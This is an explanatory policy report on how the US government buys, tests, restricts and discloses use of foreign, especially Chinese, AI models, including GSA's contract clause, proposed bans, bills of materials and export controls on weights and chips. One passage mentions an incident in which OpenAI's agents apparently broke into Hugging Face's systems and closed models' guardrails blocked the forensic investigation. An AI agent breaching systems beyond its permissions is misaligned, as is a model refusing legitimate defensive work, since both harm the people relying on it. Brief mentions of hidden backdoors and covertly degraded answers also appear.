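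The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, went further and wrote a clause for its own contracts. The first draft, in March 2026, would have limited contractors to "American AI Systems", which GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined as systems developed and produced in the US. It also prohibited AI components from any non-US entity, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026), so it would have excluded the French company Mistral as well as Alibaba. The draft would also have barred models from refusing government requests because of a vendor's "discretionary policies", a rule that would have applied to American companies' safeguards.

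After two rounds of objections, GSA issued the final clause on 28 September. It took effect as GSA policy on 19 October, though the agency plans a formal rulemaking with another round of comment. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the final clause drops the ban on foreign components and replaces the detailed neutrality rules with a single duty. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually and "prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The clause applies when a language model is a material feature of what the government buys and handles government data. It does not cover a contractor's use of AI in its own back office.

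Contractors must still use systems developed, managed and operated in the US as far as they can, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. After due diligence, they must also disclose whether anyone has modified or configured the model at a foreign government's request or to comply with its requirements. This disclosure requirement comes closer to addressing political defaults than any other part of the federal rules. Agencies should be told, for example, if a Chinese developer trained its model to comply with China's Interim Measures on generative AI.

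The disclosure duty covers only foreign governments, but it isn't limited to China's. An American developer that adjusted its model to satisfy German law on Holocaust denial might have to disclose that too, though an agency would probably not mind. If the US government asked a developer to soften its model's account of an American policy, this part of the clause would not require anyone to disclose the request.

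### Who tests the model?

GSA's clause lets the government run automated assessments of models for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Vendors don't have to pass a test before selling, but the government can suspend use of a model at any time. If it terminates the contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the order's value.

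Vendors must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that significantly increases bias or makes answers less truthful. They must normally give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model, and must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

These duties could catch accidental changes as well as deliberate ones. If a contractor's update brought back refusals, as compression did with Perplexity's smaller R1 1776, the contractor would probably have to report the change to the government. But it would notice the change only if it repeated its political tests after compressing the model. Agencies' right to test would help only if they tested for the relevant problems. An agency that checked only for American partisan bias would miss most of the restrictions that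 Liu and colleagues found in Chinese models.

### How an integrator complies

Many contractors sell products built on models they did not develop. Legal 500 points out that these contractors remain responsible for meeting the clause even if they don't control the underlying model. A contractor that rents a closed model can ask the developer for information and write the answer into a supply agreement, but one that downloads open weights often has no agreement with the developer. It can document its own fine-tuning and test the result, but it usually can't find out what instructions the developer gave its raters.

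The Professional Services Council, which represents federal contractors, told GSA in August that passing duties down to open-weight developers was unworkable (PSC, 2026). Nvidia proposed that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely takes this approach. Contractors must now pass its terms down only to subcontractors that handle government data, so a developer that publishes weights and never sees the data seems to have no obligations under the contract.

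GSA doesn't require contractors to pass down the terms on foreign control to the makers of fully open models, meaning those whose architecture, weights, code and data are all published. It makes no such exception for models with only their weights published. This distinction is sensible if the aim is to learn about defaults, because training data can help explain where a slanted answer came from. But it has little effect when the contractor runs the weights itself, because the developer then receives no government data and so probably has no terms to follow.

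### Objections to neutrality rules

The first difficulty was the word "neutrality". Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to GSA's "unbiased AI principles" and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The June draft called for a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" free of "ideological dogmas". Some officials might call a model partisan for accurately describing climate change as mainly human-caused. GSA responded by dropping most of the neutrality language and asking for factual accuracy instead.

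That helps on questions with a factual answer, but less when a model accurately describes one side of a dispute at much greater length than the other. By dropping the definitions but keeping the tests, GSA gave more influence to whoever writes the tests. "Other factors determined by the Government" could include almost anything. Publishing the test questions would make this power easier to check. If that made it too easy to train models to pass, GSA could publish the method and withhold some questions. It could also test for consistency, as Liu and colleagues did, by asking a model for help with the same task for Republican and Democratic campaigns, or about protests in China and in the US.

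A more serious objection is that politicians could use purchasing to control what models say. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 makes this more than a theoretical worry. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to drop those limits for the military. On 27 February, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon then sent the company a notice under the 2018 supply-chain act, which Homeland Security later used against DeepSeek (Mayer Brown, 2026). The dispute was about permitted uses rather than political opinions, but it shows that an administration can use a supply-chain law against a domestic company whose terms it dislikes.

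Defenders can reply that the government is acting as a customer. A ministry may require its chatbot to answer factual questions directly, just as it may require its cars to run on petrol, and a company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. The rules are also far narrower than China's Interim Measures, which govern services offered to the general public. This argument is persuasive for a chatbot that only the government will use, but weaker when a developer changes the model it sells to everyone to keep federal business, because the government's preferences then shape the answers private users receive.

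Cost is a particular problem for small firms. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) gives the example of a 200-person company selling document analysis to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have had to vouch for an AI provider whose standard terms it couldn't negotiate, at the risk of triple damages for false claims. The final clause reduces this burden. It excludes incidental AI, requires best efforts in vetting subcontractors and lets contractors rely on existing audits and certifications. But contractors still have to read the notices, run the tests and meet the deadlines, which is easier for a large company like Microsoft than for one with 200 people.

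The last objection is that purchasing rules won't change much outside government. The US federal government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, so a company with a closed model might find it cheaper to change the model for everyone than to maintain a federal version. Open weights weaken that incentive. An integrator can correct its own copy for the government while the original stays unchanged on Hugging Face, and DeepSeek has nothing to gain from complying because it cannot sell to American agencies. Supporters of the rules can fairly answer that protecting the government's own systems is worthwhile even if nobody else benefits.

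### An agency buys a chatbot built on Qwen

Suppose a federal trade office wants a chatbot to help its staff answer letters from small exporters. A software firm in Ohio fine-tunes an openly licensed Qwen model on export guidance, names the product TradeDesk and runs it on an approved American cloud service. The office buys it through GSA for $2 million. An exporter asks whether shipments to Taiwan need different paperwork from shipments to China, and TradeDesk drafts a reply that calls Taiwan a Chinese province.

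The DeepSeek order wouldn't stop this purchase, because the Ohio firm started from Qwen, which Alibaba made. The order would stop it if the firm had started from one of the versions of Qwen that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The two starting points might have similar names on Hugging Face, so the firm needs to record exactly which file it downloaded. Section 805 doesn't apply, because the buyer is a civilian office.

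GSA's clause does apply, because the language model is the main feature and staff will paste official correspondence into it. The firm would have to consider whether a model developed in the US could do the job. It should also disclose that Qwen's developer is subject to Chinese content rules and that the weights may reflect them, even if it can't show which answers the rules changed. Under the budget office's memorandum, it would describe its own training and what it knows of Alibaba's. The exemption for free, open-source models probably wouldn't apply, because the purchasing office is paying for a finished product.

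To show reasonable efforts, the firm could write a few hundred realistic export questions, change only the country in each and compare the drafts. If the answers on Taiwan were wrong, it could correct them by fine-tuning, then repeat the test on the compressed copy that staff will use. If it skipped these steps and the government's own tests found the problem, the office could suspend TradeDesk immediately. If the office terminated the contract for cause, the firm could have to pay up to $500,000 in decommissioning costs.

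Under the House chairmen's proposal, the firm would probably have to abandon Qwen, however well its corrected version performed. If it switched to Llama, the product would no longer contain Alibaba's training, but Llama could have its own mistakes about Taiwan and might handle letters in Spanish or Vietnamese worse than Qwen did. The firm would still need to test Llama on the same few hundred questions before the office relied on its answers.

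## Should governments restrict or expose private use of foreign models?

Federal purchasing rules don't restrict most private use. Airbnb can still run Qwen for its guests, and Anysphere can still sell private customers a coding model built on Kimi. As of early December 2026, no general federal law stops an American company from downloading a Chinese model's weights or requires it to tell customers that it has. Officials and members of Congress have considered several ways to change that.

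| Measure | What it would do | Who would have to comply | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import ban | Prohibit bringing in AI technology developed in China | Everyone in the US | Senate bill from January 2025, not passed |
| Blocking sanctions | Prohibit dealings with named developers | US companies and individuals | Threatened in July |
| Entity List | Require a licence to send US technology to named developers | Exporters | Already applies to Zhipu; more listings under discussion |
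| Host duties | Set security requirements and create liability | US companies hosting Chinese models | Reported as an option in July |
| Advisories | Publish warnings and advice | Nobody | Joint advisory on distillation issued in September |
| Disclosure | Make companies name the Chinese models they use | US companies using those models | Reported as under discussion in November |

### Bans and sanctions

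Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made the broadest proposal in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. His bill would prohibit importing AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China. A student who downloaded R1 for a class project would probably be importing it. The bill lapses in January 2027 if the current Congress doesn't pass it.

The idea of a ban returned in July 2026. The Decoder, citing Axios, reported in *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* that the Commerce Department had drafted rules on Chinese open models in summer 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. Staff changes and the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 then strengthened those who wanted restrictions. The White House preferred to ban particular models on security grounds rather than all of them, according to New York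 Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

A targeted ban would disrupt fewer businesses, but officials would have to decide what counts as the same model. A ban on Kimi K3 alone would not affect Composer 2, which Anysphere built on Kimi K2.5. A ban that also covered derivatives would raise the same tracing problem as the federal DeepSeek order, with far more companies to check.

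The Commerce Department's 2024 ban on Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus software, is a precedent. The department prohibited sales and updates but did not penalise customers who kept using the program. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so the ban could work without anyone searching customers' computers. A similar ban on model weights would not disable copies people had already downloaded, because those keep working without the developer's support.

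Sanctions could restrict what Americans send to a company or what they receive from it. The Commerce Department's Entity List does only the first. Zhipu is on the list, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes, but anyone can still download its models. Adding Alibaba would make it harder for the company to buy American chips but would not by itself stop Airbnb from using Qwen.

Treasury blocking sanctions prohibit nearly all dealings with a company, so they would clearly stop Americans from paying for its API. It is less clear whether they would stop Americans from using its free weights, because the 1977 law behind most such sanctions exempts "information or informational materials". Judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they halted President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, but no court appears to have decided whether it covers a model's weights.

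Representative Bill Huizenga's draft bill would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and consider both kinds of penalty, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for the same conduct. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought additions to the Entity List seemed certain. But as of 18 November, officials had not yet punished Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

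These proposals would punish a developer for how it acquired its model's abilities, regardless of what the model tells users. A developer that distilled Claude would be punished even if its model gave balanced answers about Taiwan, and heavy censorship would go unpunished if the developer had not copied another model.

### Duties for companies that host models

Many companies use Chinese models through an American cloud service. In July, Axios reported that the options included an executive order that would set security requirements for companies hosting these models and make them liable, possibly for harm a model caused a customer. The order would presumably cover a cloud company that rents access to Kimi. It would cover Airbnb, which runs Qwen for its own use, only if officials defined "host" broadly.

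Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that officials would create just enough regulatory risk to make regulated businesses avoid Chinese models. He warned that scaring off the largest cloud companies "will just drive startups to sketchier providers". OpenAI competes with these models, but the warning is sensible. A startup that moved from a large American host to an obscure foreign one might send its customers' data abroad and get a compressed copy of the model that nobody had tested.

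Hosts would be a good place to check defaults, because a test of one copy would cover every customer who uses it. But the proposals so far concentrate on security. *Red Lines* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington national security think tank, recommends that the Commerce Department write security testing practices for cloud companies. Officials could add a political test like the one Liu and colleagues used, which changes only the country in a request. Making hosts liable for slanted answers would be much harder, because a court would have to decide what a fair answer was.

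### What the September advisory asks for

A source close to the government told Axios that the administration was pursuing something "slower and more durable" than a ban, through procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure on companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) are less confident about these methods. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* cites legal scholars who consider informal presidential pressure less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute. For example, a company that drops Qwen because of a rumour has no rule to challenge in court.

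The main official warning so far is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using proxies and shared accounts to extract billions of tokens from American models. They say the Chinese government was probably aware of this. Their three immediate recommendations are for American AI developers and would not help a bank, for example, decide whether to use Qwen. The agencies advise developers to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive and share information.

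Some of the advisory's details don't fit together. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, but OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download, so Moonshot could have used its outputs without a fraudulent account. These problems don't disprove the wider accusation, but they are a reason not to base sanctions on the advisory alone.

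The recommended defence could also affect other users. Developers can show suspected distillers less of a model's reasoning, vary the style of its answers or switch the account to a weaker model without telling the user, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and not know why. If a Chinese company trained a model on the altered answers, their flaws might also reach American businesses that downloaded it.

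The agencies say Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. If they are right, Chinese models already have some defaults from American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distillation can remove guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This is possible because a developer can choose which of the original model's answers to train on. Distillation also makes a model's country of origin only a rough guide to where its defaults came from.

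### The argument for limiting private use

The chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash argue that a company adopting an AI model also adopts its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices". They compare Chinese AI models to drones from the Chinese company DJI. Police departments, farmers and power companies were already using these drones widely when the federal government restricted new foreign-made drone models in December 2025. The chairmen want the government to act sooner on Chinese AI models.

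They also worry that Chinese developers will change their terms once American companies depend on them. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such changes would be a bigger problem for a company that needed the next version of Qwen than for one that could keep using the version it already had, at least until competitors' models became much better.

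CNAS describes the risk well when it points out that widespread adoption of Chinese models could spread the Communist Party's ideology "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Its claim that this ideological alignment is deepening with every new model is harder to support, because the political scores in NIST's evaluations can't be compared over time.

CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese model release. By June 2026, the department had published three, all weeks or months late. Three days should be enough to test a model with prepared questions in several languages, but probably not to find problems nobody thought to look for.

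Companies may not do this testing themselves. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies and utilities will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". DoorDash's precautions suggest that he is too pessimistic about security, but his argument may apply better to defaults. Airbnb saves money by using Qwen, but if the model summarises a guest's complaint badly, much of the harm falls on the guest.

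The chairmen would remove Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, so a power company might have to replace a model that helps run its grid. They would also stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on Chinese models. The recommendations that Smalley and Yeni Safak describe do not include a ban on ordinary private use, so Airbnb could keep its support assistant.

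### The argument against a ban

The Atlantic Council quotes two open letters written by groups of companies in July 2026. Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, signed the first on 22 July with 178 other founders and companies. They said that denying American startups models available abroad would be a "tax on intelligence", because foreign competitors could keep using them. In a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, nearly half of those who answered used open-weight models in their products. That figure covers open-weight models from every country, so it does not show how many startups a ban on Chinese models would hurt.

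Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies signed the second letter two days later. They argued that open weights increase competition and may be one of the most important routes to AI safety. Many signatories had business interests in open models, and The Decoder says many also wanted to reduce the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed later.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, which compete with theirs on price. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July company statement that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". That denial does not settle whether Anthropic sought narrower restrictions.

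Amodei gives two reasons why a ban on business use would not address his main worries. An authoritarian government could use a powerful model for weapons or surveillance whether or not American companies used it. The ban would also probably not cover criminals, who could still download the weights. He supports limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, though that doesn't make his reasons wrong.

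The signatories to the large companies' letter expect broad access to help defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, particularly in biology, where someone might make a virus much faster than others could develop and distribute a vaccine. But he does not discuss the political defaults that ordinary customers receive, and his proposed tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks would probably miss most of them.

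An incident that summer showed how a ban could hurt defenders. Hugging Face tried to use closed models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, but the models' guardrails blocked the forensic work, according to a company statement quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). It then turned to a Chinese open-weight model running on its own systems. Weak refusals can help criminals carry out attacks, but here they helped the victim. An American open-weight model with similar abilities and fewer refusals might have worked as well, so the case supports access to open weights more directly than access to Chinese ones.

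JP Schnapper-Casteras, who wrote the Atlantic Council's article, is general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI. He asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. He would rather governments prosecute conduct, such as obtaining model outputs through fraudulent accounts. This approach would avoid having to define a Chinese model, but it would not help someone who gets a slanted answer from a legally built model.

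*Model Panic*, from the free-market R Street Institute, objects more generally that governments can restrict a particular model but not its abilities, since people will find another way to get the same result. This argument is persuasive for hacking, where one determined user can do great harm, but less so for defaults, which matter mainly when a popular product delivers them to millions of people. Barring the 50 largest consumer apps from using a censored model would greatly reduce the number of people who received its answers, even if anyone could still download it.

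### Would a ban violate free speech?

A ban on published weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. A foreign developer operating abroad could not claim the amendment's protection, but Americans have a right to receive foreign ideas. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad.

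It is unclear whether model weights are speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't read weights to learn what a developer thinks, but researchers publish them for others to study, and people use them to write text. A court might protect those activities without treating every model file as speech.

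The government's reason for the ban would matter too. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The Court relied on the risk that China would collect users' data, not on the government's other concern, that China could control what users saw. A copy of Qwen on an American company's server doesn't have to send any data to China, so the government would need another justification.

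Insecure code or poor resistance to hijacking might provide a legal basis for banning a model, because neither depends on the opinions the model expresses. If the government banned Qwen for how it describes Taiwan, however, judges would probably see the ban as a restriction on a viewpoint, which they almost never allow. Political defaults are therefore a poor legal basis for a ban, even if they are a good reason to test a model. The objection about viewpoint is much weaker against rules that only require hosts to secure their systems.

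### Naming the model on a website

The disclosure plan that Reuters reported on 18 November would require companies such as Airbnb to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan. They described it as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

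Courts generally allow the government to require short factual statements in commerce. In 2014, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld country-of-origin labels on meat. The same court struck down part of a rule on minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo that required companies to say their products had not been found to be "conflict free". The judges thought this statement forced a company to accept moral blame. A notice saying "This assistant uses Qwen, developed by Alibaba" looks more like the meat label. A notice that made Airbnb call its assistant a security risk would be easier to challenge.

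Critics can fairly object that the plan would shame companies without telling customers how their products behave. The notice would not show whether Airbnb had retrained Qwen or whether its assistant gave misleading answers. Perplexity's R1 1776 might carry the same warning as the original R1, although Perplexity removed most of the censorship. Customers might assume that a product without a notice was neutral, but the French model Mistral Large 3 did worse than China's MiniMax M2 on Ko's Taiwan questions.

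A notice could still help journalists and researchers identify which products to test. Cursor's customers learned about Kimi only because a developer noticed a leftover model name. But a company could avoid embarrassment by switching to an American model without testing either one. According to Mint, Anysphere's stated reason for considering such a switch is geopolitical risk, not a problem with the model's answers.

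Requiring companies to name every model they use, whatever its origin, would remove the stigma and most of the false reassurance. To be consistent, the requirement would also have to cover government services. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, and a rule limited to private companies would not have required the site to tell its users.

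Some proposals in Congress treat developers from different countries alike. A bipartisan House bill would have the Federal Trade Commission set transparency rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. The READ AI Models Act, which the House Science Committee approved 35 to 0, would have NIST develop standard templates for documenting models. The templates would be voluntary, so a company that didn't want to name its model wouldn't have to fill them in.

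### How an AI bill of materials would work

An AI bill of materials gives more detail than a public notice. *What's in your AI?* (Friedman, 2026) describes it as a way to track the models, data, software and services inside an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. With such a list, a company can quickly find which of its products contain a faulty component. Two common formats for these lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, already have fields for AI models.

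For a bank's support assistant, a useful list might contain these entries.

| Entry | What the supplier would record | How the bank could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Name, version and cryptographic hash | Calculate the hash from the file |
| Parent model | The exact version of Qwen it downloaded | Compare the two sets of weights |
| Later training | Data sources, dates and methods | Review the supplier's records |
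| Compression | 8-bit copy made from a 16-bit one | Inspect the file |
| Services | Cloud host, filters and system prompt version | Check contracts and settings |
| Behaviour tests | Questions, languages and results | Repeat the tests |

The supplier would add its own changes to the list it received from the model's developer and pass the combined list to the bank. If researchers found that an 8-bit model had regained its refusals, the bank could search its lists and test any product that used that model. Without a list, the bank would have to ask every supplier, and some might not know.

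Banks and other companies do not usually collect this information. An analyst quoted on longform.social says traditional checks on suppliers do not track "model ancestry, fine-tuning chains, training data inheritance, or runtime routing behaviour". Routing means sending different requests to different models, sometimes to save money. An assistant might use Llama for most questions and Qwen for long ones, so a list naming only Llama could mislead the bank.

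### Why a derivative's ancestry is hard to verify

A hash can prove that two files are identical, but it can't show that one came from the other, because even light fine-tuning of a model such as Qwen changes the hash. Suppliers could digitally sign a statement naming the parent model, but the signature would prove only who made the statement, which could still be false.

Someone who has the weights of both models can compare them. After light fine-tuning, most of the weights will still be very close to the originals, which is strong evidence of a shared origin. The comparison is harder if a company has merged several models, removed layers or done much more training. It also requires the supplier to hand over its weights, which a company selling a closed product will rarely want to do. An independent auditor could make the comparison privately, but someone would have to pay for it.

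Distillation is even harder to trace, because a version of Llama trained on R1's answers contains none of R1's weights. Its style might resemble R1's in some ways, but this is weaker evidence than shared weights because two models can learn the same style from similar training text. A company that bought its training data from another firm might not know that R1 generated any of it.

A government that required these lists would need to say how far back they should go. Tracing Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5 is useful, but listing every model whose outputs may have entered Kimi's training data would be nearly impossible, and the list would probably include American models. A workable rule could require suppliers to record every model whose weights they used or whose outputs they deliberately trained on, and let them write "unknown" for the rest. Suppliers would be tempted to write "unknown" too often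 unless buyers treated it as a reason to ask more questions.

Hemingway (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Integrity*, argues that companies cannot assure a system's output if they don't trust what went into it. This is true of a hidden backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase, because ordinary tests are unlikely to find it, but it is too strict for most political defaults, which a bank can test for without knowing the model's full history. For example, the bank can ask its assistant about Taiwan, or compare the assistant's summaries of similar complaints from different ethnic groups. The bill of materials should attach the test results to the hash of the tested copy, so the bank can tell whether they apply to the file it received.

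## Can export controls stop weights from leaving a country?

Export controls apply in the country where a model was made, unlike bans, labels and bills of materials, which apply where people use it. The developer must get a government licence, which officials can refuse, before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Export controls work fairly well for machine tools, which are heavy and have to pass through customs. Weights are much easier to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, so it fits on a portable drive, and a foreign customer can download it.

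Two governments have tried to control exports of weights anyway. The US adopted a rule in January 2025 and removed it in November 2026 without enforcing it. China published a draft in October 2026 that would cover more models, and Chinese companies already have to register some exports.

### The American control on closed weights

The Biden administration announced its AI Diffusion Rule a week before leaving office. Most of the rule concerned sales of advanced chips, but it also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that the rule exempted open models. Officials said they were worried about chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and human rights abuses.

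Entry 4E091 in the export regulations covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, that threshold first appeared in a 2023 executive order. No published model had reached it when the rule came out. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

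The Commerce Department also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open model, so the licensing threshold would rise as open models improved. Refusing to send a foreign government a closed model achieves little if that government can download a better open one for free.

Private models that companies build from published weights are harder to classify. Suppose an American firm downloads an open-weight model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, fine-tunes it on chemistry papers and keeps the result private. The firm now has a closed model above that level, even though it did almost none of the training. Requiring a licence for that model would protect very little, because anyone abroad could start from the same public file. The case for a licence gets stronger as the firm does more of the training itself, since foreigners can't download what it added. For example, Anysphere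 did most of the training behind Composer 2, so the public Kimi base would be a poor substitute for the finished model.

A licence requirement does not stop a thief from copying the weights, so the rule also set security conditions for how companies stored their most advanced models. Those conditions might have protected closed weights better than the licences did, because few American companies planned to sell their best weights to foreign buyers.

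None of this was ever enforced. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Companies would have had to start complying with most of it two days later. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, so accounts differ on when the rule ended. ChinaTalk says May 2025, but 4E091 was not formally removed until 19 November 2026. A related provision was removed with it, according to National Law Review (2026). That provision would have extended the control to some weights that companies produced abroad using American technology.

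Even if the government had enforced the rule, it would have had almost no effect on the defaults in open-weight models. Meta could still have published Llama worldwide, with whatever political lean it had. Airbnb could still have downloaded Qwen, because American export rules don't cover what comes into the country.

### Why published weights fall outside US export law

US export law covers information as well as goods, so an engineer can break it by emailing a design to the wrong person. But the regulations exclude most published information and software, meaning material made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it. A developer that puts its weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download therefore doesn't need an export licence, but one that sends the same file privately to a foreign customer might. The exclusion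 would apply less clearly to a model that only approved users could download.

A company can avoid export controls on a model by releasing its weights to everybody, because the controls exclude published material. One reason for the exclusion is that a licence cannot keep foreigners from reading what is already public. Another is constitutional, because a rule that requires permission to publish resembles a licence to speak. American courts view such rules with great suspicion, although they have not decided whether weights are speech.

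The US government has tried to control published software before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption software as a munition, so people needed a licence to export it. Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. Supporters also printed PGP's source code in books, which the controls did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. In 2000 the government loosened most of the controls and let people post encryption source code online if they notified officials.

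The encryption case shows that the exclusion of published information from export controls can be changed. The Commerce Department wrote an exception that kept some published encryption software under its control, and it could try to write one for weights. That exception would have to apply before a developer published a model, and it would probably be challenged in court. The case is also usually cited as proof that controls on published code fail, which is a fair reading of the history.

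Weights are also harder to recreate than encryption software, which makes controls more useful. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a published mathematical description, so keeping one program in the country made little difference. But very few organisations can train a leading model, even with a full description of how someone else did it. Keeping unpublished weights in the country could therefore delay foreigners much more than keeping PGP there would have, provided the developer wants to keep the weights private and nobody steals them.

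### What the US can still control

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only "at the right chokepoints". The United States has recently tried applying controls at two points other than the weights file: the hosted service and the chips.

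On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted access to two hosted models by telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. This included foreigners inside the US, because American law can treat giving technology to a foreign national as an export even if nothing crosses a border. According to Khawam, Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. The department soon withdrew the order, and 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from a city agency in Shenzhen, lists the withdrawal in its issue of 6 July.

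The order stopped foreigners from using the models. No order could have done that if Anthropic had published the weights. But it was very blunt, and its legal basis is debatable because customers of a hosted model receive its answers and never its weights. A government that treats every answer as an export could, in principle, require a licence for any chatbot with foreign users.

The rule that abolished 4E091 also restricts access to advanced chips. It requires a licence to supply them to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power over the internet to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Before the rule, a Chinese developer that could not buy the chips could often rent time on them in another country. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that were already providing such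 access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The licence requirement starts at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Running at 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 760 H100s would take about two years to do 2 × 10^25 operations, which ChinaTalk gives as the size of the largest Chinese training runs. A developer that wanted to finish a run of that size in three months would need over 6,000 H100s, and therefore a licence, but it could fine-tune an existing model on a few dozen without one. The rule adds together the processing performance of data centres that share work, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by splitting a large run between several sites.

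Controlling chips is a more promising way to slow Chinese developers than controlling weights was, because a chip can be in only one place and a government can tell its owner to stop renting it out. But chip controls affect only future models, and Chinese companies can still use chips at home. The controls also apply regardless of what a model says, so a Chinese developer would lose access to foreign data centres even if it removed every political restriction from its next model.

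### What China has proposed

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The catalogue dates from 2001. It affected the dispute over TikTok in 2020, when China added algorithms to the list after the first Trump administration threatened to ban the app unless its owner sold the American business (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

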